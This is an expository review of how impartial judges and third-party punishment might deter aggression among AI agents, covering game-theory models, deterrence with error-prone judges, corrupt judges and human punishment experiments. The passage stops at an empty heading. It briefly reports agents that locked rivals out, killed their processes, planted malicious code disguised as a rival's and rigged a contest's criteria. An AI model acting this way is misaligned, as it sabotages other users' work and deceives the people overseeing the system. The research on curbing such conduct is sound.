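# Fair judges and third-party punishment as restraints on aggression among AI agents

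## What counts as aggression, and what a fair judge can do

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task over many steps and acts on other software. Agents often share systems, and the people who instruct them do not always talk to each other. Suppose one user tells an agent to rewrite a company's server program in Rust, and another user tells a different agent to rewrite it in Go. The company runs one server program, so at most one of the agents can succeed. Either agent could stop and ask a human, or it could lock its rival out of the machine. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), many runs ended with one agent locking the other out.

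A third party could pass on information, since an agent that finds its work overwritten may suspect malice when the other agent was only following conflicting orders. It could also penalize attackers, so that they gain less from an attack. A fair judge is a third party that takes no part in the contest and judges the agents' conduct or work by stated criteria, regardless of who they are. AI agents currently have, in Anthropic's words, "no court to appeal to". Whether something like a court would restrain them depends partly on which behavior one wants to restrain.

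### Three measures of aggression

An agent is aggressive when it attacks or harms another agent to get its way. Researchers need to measure aggression before they can claim that a judge reduced it. They have used at least three measures, which can give conflicting results.

One form of aggression is hostile language. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models debate under threat of elimination and used another language model to rate every answer against a rubric. They define aggressiveness as criticism that belittles, mocks or insults opponents personally instead of addressing the substance of their arguments. Their main score, over-competition, combines aggressiveness with puffery (inflated claims for one's own work), incendiary tone (alarmist language meant to frighten or anger) and sycophancy (flattery of the judge or of peers). Only aggressiveness is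 clearly an attack on another agent. A drop in over-competition could therefore come mostly from less boasting, so readers need to check the separate ratings to see whether aggressiveness fell.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, ignore words and count moves. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of timesteps in which it picks the action that lowers the other agent's reward:

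aggressiveness = (timesteps in which the agent played the harmful action) ÷ (all timesteps considered)

Their agents play Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". Two doves get 0 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 5 while the dove gets −2, and two hawks get −10 each. Playing hawk lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 points if the opponent plays dove and by 15 if it plays hawk. An agent's aggressiveness is how often it plays hawk. Unlike a rubric, this measure requires no interpretation, but a high score doesn't always mean conflict. When one agent has learned to play hawk and the other to yield, they rarely both play hawk, and together they earn 3 points, while two doves earn 0. A judge who persuaded the hawk to play dove would therefore lower the pair's total payoff.

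The idea of counting harmful moves goes back at least to Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam; two hits take a rival out of play for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of beam shots, counting misses the same as hits, by the time both agents were in play.

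The remaining measure is sabotage of another agent's work, which is the closest to what a system's owner would worry about. Anthropic describes agents that disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed a rival's processes, and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's. In its summary figures, however, it sorts runs by whether the conflict ended by force, by all but one agent giving up, by truce, or not at all. Some runs that ended in a truce included a lockout first, so a truce does not mean that nobody attacked.

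An agent can sabotage a rival politely or insult it without lowering the rival's score, so a judge's success on one measure of aggression is little evidence of success on the others.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most of the evidence on punishment comes from games in which nobody insults anybody or breaks anything. The players face a social dilemma: each gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

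| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 point more in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same choice, so two players who each reason correctly earn 1 point each when they could have earned 2. The pair does worse by defecting because cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point but raises the other's by 2.

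Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting here. Greed is the motive to defect against a cooperator, which earns 3 instead of 2, and fear is the motive to defect against a defector, which earns 1 instead of 0. A third party who could guarantee that the other player will cooperate would remove the fear but not the greed, so reassurance alone does not solve the dilemma. In Chicken, defection does not dominate, because a player who expects a hawk does better to play dove. Leibo and colleagues still count some versions of Chicken as social dilemmas because greed alone satisfies their definition.

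A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Members choose how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens a round, and every token paid in returned 0.4 to every member, including the one who paid it. Write *g* for a player's own contribution and *G* for the sum of all four. The player then earns

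20 − *g* + 0.4 *G*

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other three do, so keeping everything is the dominant choice. For the group, the same token yields 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a gain of 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the contributors get 24 each. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) point out in *Social norms and human cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game with two players who must contribute everything or nothing. This is why findings from either game come up in arguments about the other.

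### Who punishes, and at whose expense

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, take punishment to mean accepting a loss to oneself in order to harm others. The loss matters to them because it makes it puzzling that anyone would punish.

Retaliation is the simplest case of hitting back, with the victim striking at whoever harmed it. It does not always meet Raihani and Bshary's definition of punishment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a victim can answer defection with defection and lose nothing in that round, because defection already gave the higher payoff. Raihani and Bshary acknowledge that other researchers count such responses as punishment, along with withholding help, but they prefer to keep the word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least temporarily.

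In peer punishment, a member of the group pays to reduce another member's payoff. Fehr and Gächter added a stage to their game in which players saw what each member had contributed and could assign one another up to ten points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. The punisher is also one of the people the free rider short-changed, so peer punishment overlaps with retaliation.

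Raihani and Bshary emphasize that the punisher is also a competitor. If the contributor with 24 tokens spends 1 on a punishment point, the free rider with 44 loses 4.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 16.6. Someone who cared only about relative standing would have reason to do the same. Raihani and Bshary argue that much human punishment has this competitive motive, and they point out that it often falls on people who did nothing wrong (punishing those who cooperate is called antisocial punishment). They suggest that punishment could work better under institutions that remove the punisher's relative payoff or status as a consideration, which is probably the best general reason for wanting an outsider to punish.

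Third-party punishment is punishment by someone the offence did not harm. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher studied people who had to pay to enforce a norm whose violation had not affected their own payoffs. Any punishment by a fair judge is third-party punishment, but an unharmed bystander can still have favourites, so not every third-party punisher is a fair judge.

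A sanctioning institution is a standing arrangement with known rules for penalizing offenders. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, created a small one called the police. Players could pay €0.50 for it before they knew what anyone had contributed to the pot, and each member who then contributed nothing lost €1.00 for every player who had paid for the police. Peer punishment in the same experiment also cost €0.50 and took €1.00 from the target, but players decided afterwards and paid only for the offenders they chose to punish. Traulsen and colleagues remark that peer punishment "resembles revenge", whereas an institution takes planning and costs the same in a year without crime. When one central punisher acts for the group, the target also has no opportunity to strike back, as *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise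 Eliminates Perverse Punishment* notes, and punishers with different ideas of what a member owes cannot clash.

Punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a member who contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes how this second-order free riding can cause the whole arrangement to collapse. An AI judge may have no payoff of its own to sacrifice, in which case whoever runs the system bears the cost, and the problem becomes who will fund the judge rather than why it would bother to punish.

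### A judge's powers

A judge could have any of the following powers, in rising order of force:

1. Commenting: the judge tells the agents what it thinks of their conduct or work, and they are free to ignore it.
2. Scoring: the judge attaches a number to each agent, which others can compare and remember.
3. Moving on an agent's behalf: agents hand their decision to a mediator, a third party that acts for them by a rule published in advance.
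4. Ordering payment: the judge shifts payoff from one agent to another. In the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues study, the agents agree beforehand on transfers that depend on what each of them does.
5. Fining: the judge takes payoff away from an offender, and the victim need not receive any of it.
6. Excluding: the judge removes an agent from the game for a time or for good.

Fines and exclusions count as punishment only when an offence triggers them. Ma and colleagues told their debaters that the loser would be removed from the platform. This removal was not punishment in that sense, because it was for losing rather than for insulting anyone. The threat of it was the source of the pressure to compete.

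A judge's comments are not punishment, and neither are its scores until something of value depends on them. That line is easy to blur, because a debater who expects elimination has reason to read a low score as a warning. A mediator might cooperate for its clients only when every player has delegated to it, and defect otherwise. A player who refuses then loses the benefit of cooperation, but Raihani and Bshary do not count withholding a benefit as punishment. A transfer that both sides agreed to in advance works more like a price. One that a judge orders afterwards, up to the damage done, is compensation, which Raihani and Bshary list with expulsion among the alternatives to punishment. But an expelled agent loses every later payoff, so expulsion for an offence is probably better classed as the heaviest punishment available.

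### What makes a judge fair

It helps to test fairness in four separate parts, because the word is vague and a judge can have one part but lack another.

A judge is indifferent to identity if its verdict depends on what an agent did, regardless of which agent did it. To test this, an experimenter can swap only the agents' names in a record and check whether the verdict still goes to whichever agent is now named as having committed the act. Ma and colleagues deliberately built a biased judge, which praised certain agents and criticised others regardless of the quality of their proposals.

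An impartial judge can still blame the wrong party, and this is more likely when agents disguise their code as a rival's. To test a judge's accuracy, experimenters need cases where they already know the culprit. Some systems are designed to punish without singling out the culprit. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, for example, examines sanctions that a central authority imposes on an entire group.

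A consistent judge treats like cases alike, which can be checked by showing it the same case twice. A proportionate judge responds more strongly to worse offences. People appear to have some sense of proportion. Fehr and Gächter found that players punished free riders more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, and Fehr and Fischbacher found that third parties punished more heavily when a distribution norm was broken more severely. The police in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment could not show proportion, because players paid in either €0.50 or nothing, so all defectors had committed the same offence.

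A judge could pass all four tests and still favour one side if the stated criteria favour that side. In some of Anthropic's runs, the agents agreed to settle their dispute by a performance contest, and the agent working in Rust had reasoned beforehand about which measures would look neutral but that Rust would probably win. Even a perfectly fair referee of that contest would probably have given the Rust agent the result it wanted. It therefore matters who chooses a judge's criteria, even when the judge applies them evenly.

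### Restraint is not contribution

Restraint (leaving rivals alone) and contribution (paying into a common pot) are different outcomes, so evidence that a judge or a fine produces one may not apply to the other. In Gathering, an agent that stands still all game is unaggressive but helps no one. A free rider in a public goods game attacks no one, but each token it keeps deprives every other member of 0.4, so a measure based on lowered rewards could class it as an aggressor.

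Leibo and colleagues show most clearly that the two can diverge. Alongside Gathering, they trained agents on Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt a prey and both receive a reward if both are near it when it is caught. Cooperating means holding fire in Gathering and joining the other wolf in Wolfpack. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to a table of payoffs, but the same factor encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack.

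Language-model agents show something similar. When Anthropic had swarms of them build a computer game together, agents running older models kept submitting changes that conflicted with each other. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided this, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others.

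## Theory of when punishment by a third party deters

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that an agent gains *g* by attacking a rival, and that a judge then examines every agent's conduct. The judge fines an attacker with probability *p* and an innocent agent with probability *e*. The fine is *F* either way. On average an attacker ends up with *g* − *pF*. An agent that holds back ends up with −*eF*, because the judge sometimes fines the wrong agent. Holding back is at least as good as attacking when −*eF* ≥ *g* − *pF*, which rearranges to

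(*p* − *e*) *F* ≥ *g*

The left side of the condition is the extra fine an agent expects because it attacked. Fines it would have paid anyway do not affect its decision. The condition also omits the harm to the victim, so a fine equal to that harm may be too small to deter an attack or larger than necessary.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so *g* = 1. The fine that deters then depends on how often the judge is right:

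| Judge | *p* | *e* | Smallest fine that deters | Average loss of an innocent agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Errs sometimes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| Errs often | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Ignores conduct | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | half of any fine |

The judge who errs often still catches half of all attackers, but needs a fine three and a half times as large as the one needed by the judge who errs sometimes. When *p* equals *e*, the left side of the condition is zero and no fine is large enough to deter attacks. This is true of a judge who fines by identity. Suppose it fines an agent it dislikes nine times in ten and an agent it likes one time in ten, whatever either of them does. Neither agent pays more for attacking, so a larger fine takes more money from the disliked agent without deterring either one. If agents can frame each other so well that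 *e* exceeds *p*, attacking lowers an agent's expected fine, and fines encourage aggression.

A judge with milder favouritism can still deter aggression. For example, a judge might fine a disliked agent with probability 0.9 if it attacks and 0.6 if it does not, and a favourite with probabilities 0.3 and 0. Attacking raises the probability of a fine by 0.3 for both agents, so a fine of 3.33 points deters both. But the disliked agent loses 2 points a round on average even when it behaves well, while the favourite loses nothing. Deterrence requires only that verdicts depend partly on conduct, and fairness requires much more. An experiment in which a judge reduces aggression therefore does not show that the judge was fair.

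The last column of the table shows what an innocent agent loses per round when everybody complies and the judge sets the smallest fine that works. This loss is *eg*/(*p* − *e*), which exceeds *g* whenever *p* is less than twice *e*. Under the judge who errs often, an innocent agent loses 1.5 points a round to prevent attacks that would have earned each attacker 1 point. These losses arise because the judge examines everyone in every round. A judge who opened a case only after real damage would fine nobody in a population where nobody attacks.

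An agent is better off leaving if it expects to lose more in mistaken fines than its work is worth. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studied the value of reducing such errors. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* credits Kaplow and Shavell with the point that errors discourage people from socially desirable activities.

### Which mistakes matter more

Lowering the chance of convicting the innocent (*e*) by 0.1 deters exactly as much as raising the chance of convicting the guilty (*p*) by 0.1. Economists of law attribute this result to a 1986 paper by Png. It is hard to reconcile with the legal maxim that letting several guilty people go is better than convicting one innocent person. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* explains that acquitting the guilty makes crime more attractive and convicting the innocent makes honesty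 less attractive.

Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) accept that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, but show that they have opposite effects on the costs of punishment. A wrongful conviction adds a punishment that someone has to carry out and someone else has to bear, while a wrongful acquittal avoids one.

Png's result also depends on agents caring only about their average payoff. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that it fails when agents dislike risk. If each lost point matters more to an agent the fewer points it has left, the same fine hurts an innocent agent more than a guilty one, because only the guilty agent has *g* in the balance it pays from. Wrongful fines therefore weaken deterrence more than missed offences do.

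Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned whether wrongful convictions weaken deterrence at all, and Rizzolli and Saraceno note that other scholars have criticised his argument. Under the condition above, the answer depends on the kind of mistake. If a judge sometimes blames an agent for another agent's attack, this can happen to an agent whether or not it has attacked somebody itself, so the risk raises *p* and *e* equally and doesn't change the gap between them. But if the judge stops looking once it has somebody to blame, the real attacker escapes, and *p* falls for everyone. This fall in *p* could be large among software agents that disguise their code as a rival's.

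### What the condition assumes

The derivation assumes that agents respond to payoffs. A language model told to finish a task no matter what may ignore a fine, however large. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model takes fines into account.

The condition also assumes that the judge can collect the fine. An agent with only 2 points cannot pay a fine of 5, so a judge who makes many errors may be unable to deter it by fines alone. If *W* is the most that an agent can lose, the gap *p* − *e* must be at least *g*/*W*, which is 0.5 when *W* = 2 and *g* = 1. How a sanction should adjust to the chance of catching offenders is one of the central questions in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005). For a judge who never fines the innocent, the condition reduces to *F* ≥ *g*/*p*, so halving the chance of detection doubles the fine needed, and higher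 fines can make up for less detection only until they reach *W*.

The judge must also tell the guilty from the innocent at least sometimes, or *p* − *e* is zero. Finally, the derivation does not explain why anyone would act as judge.

### Second-order free riding

Second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, earn more than punishers. If agents copy whoever earns most, punishers disappear and defectors return.

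*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) describes two difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to punish those who fail to punish. First, this second round of punishment also burdens whoever carries it out, so the same problem recurs at every further level. Second, if everybody contributes to the common pot, nobody has occasion to punish, and punishers look exactly like cooperators who would never punish. Such cooperators can then become common by chance, and a defector who arrives later goes unpunished.

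*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies agents that can read each other's strategies, so none can hide a reluctance to punish. Some agents take from unconditional cooperators, because unconditional cooperation lets defectors prosper. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading unnoticed, but it punishes the most generous agents in the population. Other agents, called protectors, take from anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators. Either policy stabilizes full cooperation among conditional cooperators, but an agent following one policy will punish an agent following the other.

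*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) finds in its model that a remaining population of defectors protects punishers by absorbing selection pressure that would otherwise favour second-order free riders. Most work on second-order free riding has instead tried to reduce what punishers lose by punishing or to make the funding of punishment visible.

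### Coordinated peer punishment

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models peers who can agree to punish together. Agents meet in groups of 18 and interact for 25 periods on average. In the first period, willing punishers give up some of their payoff to signal their willingness. They then cooperate and punish defectors only if enough others have signalled. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal.

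Acting together also lowers the total cost of punishing. In the benchmark version, punishing one defector alone would cost a punisher 1.5 times as much as cooperating. Each punisher's cost falls with the square of the number taking part, so with four punishers it is about 0.09 times the cost of cooperating each, or 0.375 in total. Boyd and colleagues justify this by arguing that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the total cost did not fall with numbers, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable.

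A punisher benefits from its role only when its group has exactly the required number of punishers, because punishment and cooperation would both end if it withdrew. If there are fewer, its signal is wasted, and if there are more, the others could have punished without it. Punishers and non-punishers can therefore coexist stably at the point where the gains in groups with exactly enough punishers balance the losses in other groups.

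Whether that point exists and whether a population can reach it depend on three conditions. First, the required number of punishers must be large enough to make punishing worthwhile. When a contribution produces twice what the contributor gives up, and group members are no more alike than they would be by chance, a policy of waiting for only one or two other punishers is never stable. Second, punishers must start above a minimum share of the population, because a population without any is also stable. However, they can spread even when rare if group members resemble each other slightly more than strangers do and a contribution produces four times what the contributor gives up. For this resemblance, Boyd and colleagues used a relatedness of 0.07, their rough figure for human foraging groups. Third, signaling must require a large enough sacrifice that individuals do not gain by signaling and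 then leaving the punishing to others.

In this model, second-order free riders, which cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish, survive but do not take over. They displace the agents that neither cooperate nor punish, but not the punishers, because in some groups every punisher is still needed. When a group of 18 needs four punishers, it achieves about two thirds of the gains that higher requirements could bring.

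In the model, only defectors can be punished. The title of *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) states what happens without that restriction. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reports more generally that in evolutionary models where agents may punish anyone, punishment can stop helping cooperation, and punishment of contributors can become common. A coalition of AI agents that can fine anyone would be vulnerable to this problem. A judge bound by stated criteria would avoid it only if the agents cannot use those criteria to get cooperators punished.

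### Punishment funded in advance

Sigmund and colleagues compare peer punishment with pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund before they play the public goods game. Each member of a group of five can contribute 1 unit, which the model triples and divides among the other four. If everyone contributes, each earns 2. A pool-punisher also pays 0.7 into the fund beforehand, and every free rider in the group then loses 0.7 for each pool-punisher present. A peer-punisher pays nothing in advance but spends 0.7 per free rider to take 0.7 from each.

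Paying in advance exposes second-order free riders. The fund's accounts show who has not paid, even in a round in which everyone contributed to the pot, so the fund can fine those members as well. Agents copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something at random. Sigmund and colleagues derive how common each strategy becomes in the long run when copying is strict and experiments are rare. For a population of 100, their formulas give these shares:

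| Kinds of punishment available | Second-order free riders go unpunished | Second-order free riders are punished too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | Pool-punishers 14% | Pool-punishers 100% |
| Peer only | Peer-punishers 94% | Peer-punishers 94% |
| Both | Peer-punishers 95%, pool-punishers 0.3% | Pool-punishers 100% |

The fund therefore beats peer punishment only if it also fines members who refuse to pay for it. A stable population of pool-punishers earns 1.3 per member, because everyone keeps paying 0.7 into the fund even when there is nobody to fine, whereas peer-punishers who meet no defectors earn the full 2.

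Both kinds of punishment also depend on members being free to stay out of the game for a payoff better than universal defection and worse than successful cooperation. Staying out earns 1 in the simulations. This payoff must be below 1.3 for pool punishment to become established and below 2 for peer punishment. Agents in a population of defectors earn 0, so they drift into staying out. Once few defectors are left to exploit them, contributors can do well again, until defectors return. Each cycle gives punishers another chance to spread. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) explains that without this chance, punishers may take so long to invade a population of defectors that most of the time there is neither punishment nor cooperation. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, only free riders remained.

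This restriction matters less when a judge is designed than when it has to evolve. An operator of a shared system can install a judge and charge every agent for it from the start, rather than wait for one to emerge by imitation. But a judge that runs on voluntary payments will still lose them unless refusing to pay has consequences. Sigmund and colleagues left out punishment of contributors and did not specify how members set up the fund or who would oversee it.

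### A private judge without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a judge who cannot seize anything. The model draws on the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, where a merchant could sell bad goods and leave before the buyer noticed. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β.

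If all traders knew how everyone had behaved, they could punish a cheat by cheating it in return, even if it had not cheated them. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this keeps trade honest when traders value the future enough. In their version without this information, where no two traders ever meet twice and none knows anything about a partner's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

The judge repairs this by selling information and hearing complaints. Every trade goes through six steps:

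1. Query. Each trader may pay *Q* to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. Trade. Each trader is honest or cheats.
3. Appeal. A trader may complain to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only if it queried beforehand.
4. Judgment. If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages *J*. Otherwise it awards nothing.
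5. Payment. The cheat may pay, at a cost to itself of *f*(*J*), which is at least *J* because transferring wealth can waste some of it. It may also refuse, at no immediate cost.
6. Record. The judge keeps a permanent list of unpaid judgments.

In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues study, traders query, deal honestly with partners who have also queried and have clean records, and cheat everyone else. Cheating here can mean refusing to trade, so a trader with an unpaid judgment earns nothing from then on. Because a trader can appeal only if it has queried, a trader who wants protection for itself also gathers the information that deters cheating against others. This removes one form of second-order free riding, and the query fees pay the judge.

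The arrangement holds when

(1 − *Q*) δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)]

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a trader gives to the next trade relative to the present one, and it is close to 1 when trade is frequent. Read from the right, the condition first requires the damages to be worth at least what an appeal costs, or victims will not complain. The damages must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, which is the earlier deterrence condition with *g* = α − 1 and a judge who never errs. The left side, which the earlier condition lacked, is the value of all future honest trade, net of the cost of queries. If the damages exceeded this value, a cheat would abandon the market rather than pay.

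Milgrom and colleagues give an extreme example in which the arrangement only just works. An honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, a query costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 6. Damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel the extra profit from cheating without exceeding the value of future trade, and the 3 that reach the victim exactly cover the appeal.

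The model assumes that the judge is always right, and a calculation with its mildest example shows how much that helps. In that example cheating earns 2, a query costs 0.5, and with a perfect judge δ must be at least 0.67. If the judge instead catches 80% of cheats and wrongly fines 10% of honest traders, and the fines do not go back to the traders, the fine must rise to 1.43. The average honest trade is then worth only 0.36 after the query and mistaken fines, so δ must be at least 0.8. With the judge who errs often, the fine of 5 costs an honest trader 1.5 per trade on average, three times what the trade is worth after the query, so traders will not stay in the market however patient they are. A judge whose only threat is exclusion from future business cannot make up for inaccuracy with heavier fines.

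Like the corresponding results for mediators and contracts, the theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, not that agents will reach it. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to query and everybody to cheat, because no trader gains by being the first to change. Deterrence also requires the record to stay attached to the trader. Milgrom and colleagues admit that they do not explain how news of dishonesty passed between trading centres. An AI agent that could return under a new name would escape its record, much as a trader would by moving to a centre the news had not reached.

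Historians dispute the history behind the model. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialized commercial law. This undermines the model as a historical account, but the incentives it describes do not depend on that history.

### When the judge takes bribes or extorts

A corrupt judge can take a bribe from a cheat to hide an unpaid judgment, which makes cheating less likely to be punished. It can also threaten an honest trader with a false record unless the trader pays, so being honest protects traders less.

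Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who extorts honest traders. Before a trader with a clean record makes a query, the judge may demand payment and commit itself to reporting an unpaid judgment against the trader if it refuses. In their equilibrium, a trader who has never paid refuses, skips the query and loses one round of trade. A trader who pays once can expect the judge to extort it in every later round, for up to as much as the trader could gain by cheating. Staying honest then has no value for the trader, so it does best to cheat at once and ignore the resulting judgment.

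Traders will refuse the first demand, however small, if

α − *Q* ≤ (1 − *Q*) δ/(1 − δ)

This condition is stricter than the one for an honest judge, where the left side is α − 1. In the extreme example above, future trade is worth 6 but α − *Q* is 6.67, so the arrangement that only just worked with an honest judge fails with one who can extort. Traders would need δ of about 0.91 instead of 0.9. Each refusal costs the judge a fee, so when the condition holds, it gains nothing by making threats, even if victims cannot warn anyone else.

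Milgrom and colleagues did not solve the case in which a cheat bribes the judge. They expected it to be the hardest to prevent, since a cheat whose judgment is kept hidden can cheat again and share the proceeds with the judge, and the next victim is not there to object. An AI judge may have no use for money, but the model gives a reason to ask what its operator earns from each case and from whom.

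### The punishment dilemma

Without a judge or a shared record, agents have to form their own opinions of each other. Suppose Ben cheats Ada, and Ada later refuses to help him. Carl did not see Ben cheat and still thinks well of him. To Carl, Ada's refusal looks like plain defection, so he refuses to help her, and someone who thinks well of Ada may then hold that against Carl. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, call this the punishment dilemma. The only sanction here is refusing help, but agents could misread a third party's fine in the same way.

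Pires and Santos model a population of 100 adaptive agents that stand in for people. One agent at a time can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. An agent always helps, never helps, or discriminates by helping only those it considers good. Agents copy strategies that earn more. Observers judge the helper by one of four norms. All four approve of helping someone with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing to, but they disagree about how to treat someone with a bad one:

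| Norm | Helping someone bad | Refusing someone bad |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, an observer excuses a justified refusal to help only if the observer shares the refuser's low opinion of the recipient. When opinions are private and the error rate is 1%, opinions diverge and cooperation falls to nearly zero under every norm except Image Score. Image Score ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreement about that reputation doesn't reduce cooperation, but cooperation still stays below 65%.

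Pires and Santos then add an artificial agent that always discriminates. Members of the population meet it with a set probability and judge it only by whether it helps, a simplification based on research into how people judge machines. Under Image Score and Simple Standing, cooperation rises even if only a small share of encounters are with the agent. Shunning and Stern Judging require a larger share, beyond which cooperation jumps to almost everyone.

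The artificial agent raises cooperation by widening the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors, so that refusals fall more often on agents that never help. Cooperation increased both under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, where disagreement about reputations fell, and under Shunning, where it rose, so the effect does not depend on greater agreement. The artificial agent does have to discriminate, because one that helped everyone reduced cooperation under Image Score and Simple Standing, and one that helped nobody reduced it in most cases. Where the discriminating agent was common enough, most of the population stopped discriminating and helped everyone, leaving the artificial agent to refuse defectors.

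Pires and Santos ran no experiments with people. Their artificial agent is a participant, not an outside judge, though like a judge it applies a fixed rule to everyone. They assume that all copies of the agent share one opinion of each person, either through a common database or because there is only one system. Agents from different developers, with separate memories, could disagree with each other just as members of the population do.

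## Experiments with people and animals on punishment and impartial enforcers

### Peer punishment in the laboratory

The deterrence condition assumes that somebody imposes the fine and that its target responds. If people cared only about money and expected the same of everyone else, nobody would pay to punish in a one-off game among strangers. The threat of punishment would therefore not be credible, and nobody would contribute to a common pot.

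Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich in 1996. The students played ten rounds of the public goods game with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the same four people stayed together. In others a computer drew new groups before each round, so a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same three people next time. Players never learned who the others were, and in the fixed groups the computer shuffled the list of contributions every round so that nobody could build a reputation. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

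| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Every student played both versions, and some sessions began with punishment while others added it halfway, so neither the choice of students nor the order of play explains the gap. One other difference was that players saw each member's contribution in the version with punishment but only the total in the version without it, so some of the increase could have come from being observed. Later experiments that showed individual contributions in both versions still found large increases in many places, so observation is unlikely to be the main cause.

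Part of the effect came from the threat alone. When a session added punishment halfway, contributions jumped in the very next round, before anyone had punished. The threat was also credible. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that player's earnings for the round. If the other three players contribute 17 tokens each, someone who keeps everything earns 40.4 tokens but has about 13 left after the average punishment, while someone who also contributes 17 earns 30.2.

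Players who contributed less than the full 20 tokens and were punished usually contributed more in the next round. This happened in 89% of 125 cases in the fixed groups and in 78% of 368 cases in the new groups, even though punished players in the new groups then faced different people.

Punishment lowers earnings at first, because it reduces both the target's earnings and the punisher's. The fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it only from the fourth round on, and the new groups only in the last two rounds. By the last round, earnings with punishment were about 20% higher in fixed groups and 10% higher in new ones.

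*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) made it even harder to explain punishment by self-interest. Participants played six rounds with punishment and six without, and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could never benefit from a free rider's later improvement. Players punished anyway, and contributions rose. Fehr and Gächter proposed that negative emotions towards free riders drive this punishment.

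### Bystanders who pay to punish

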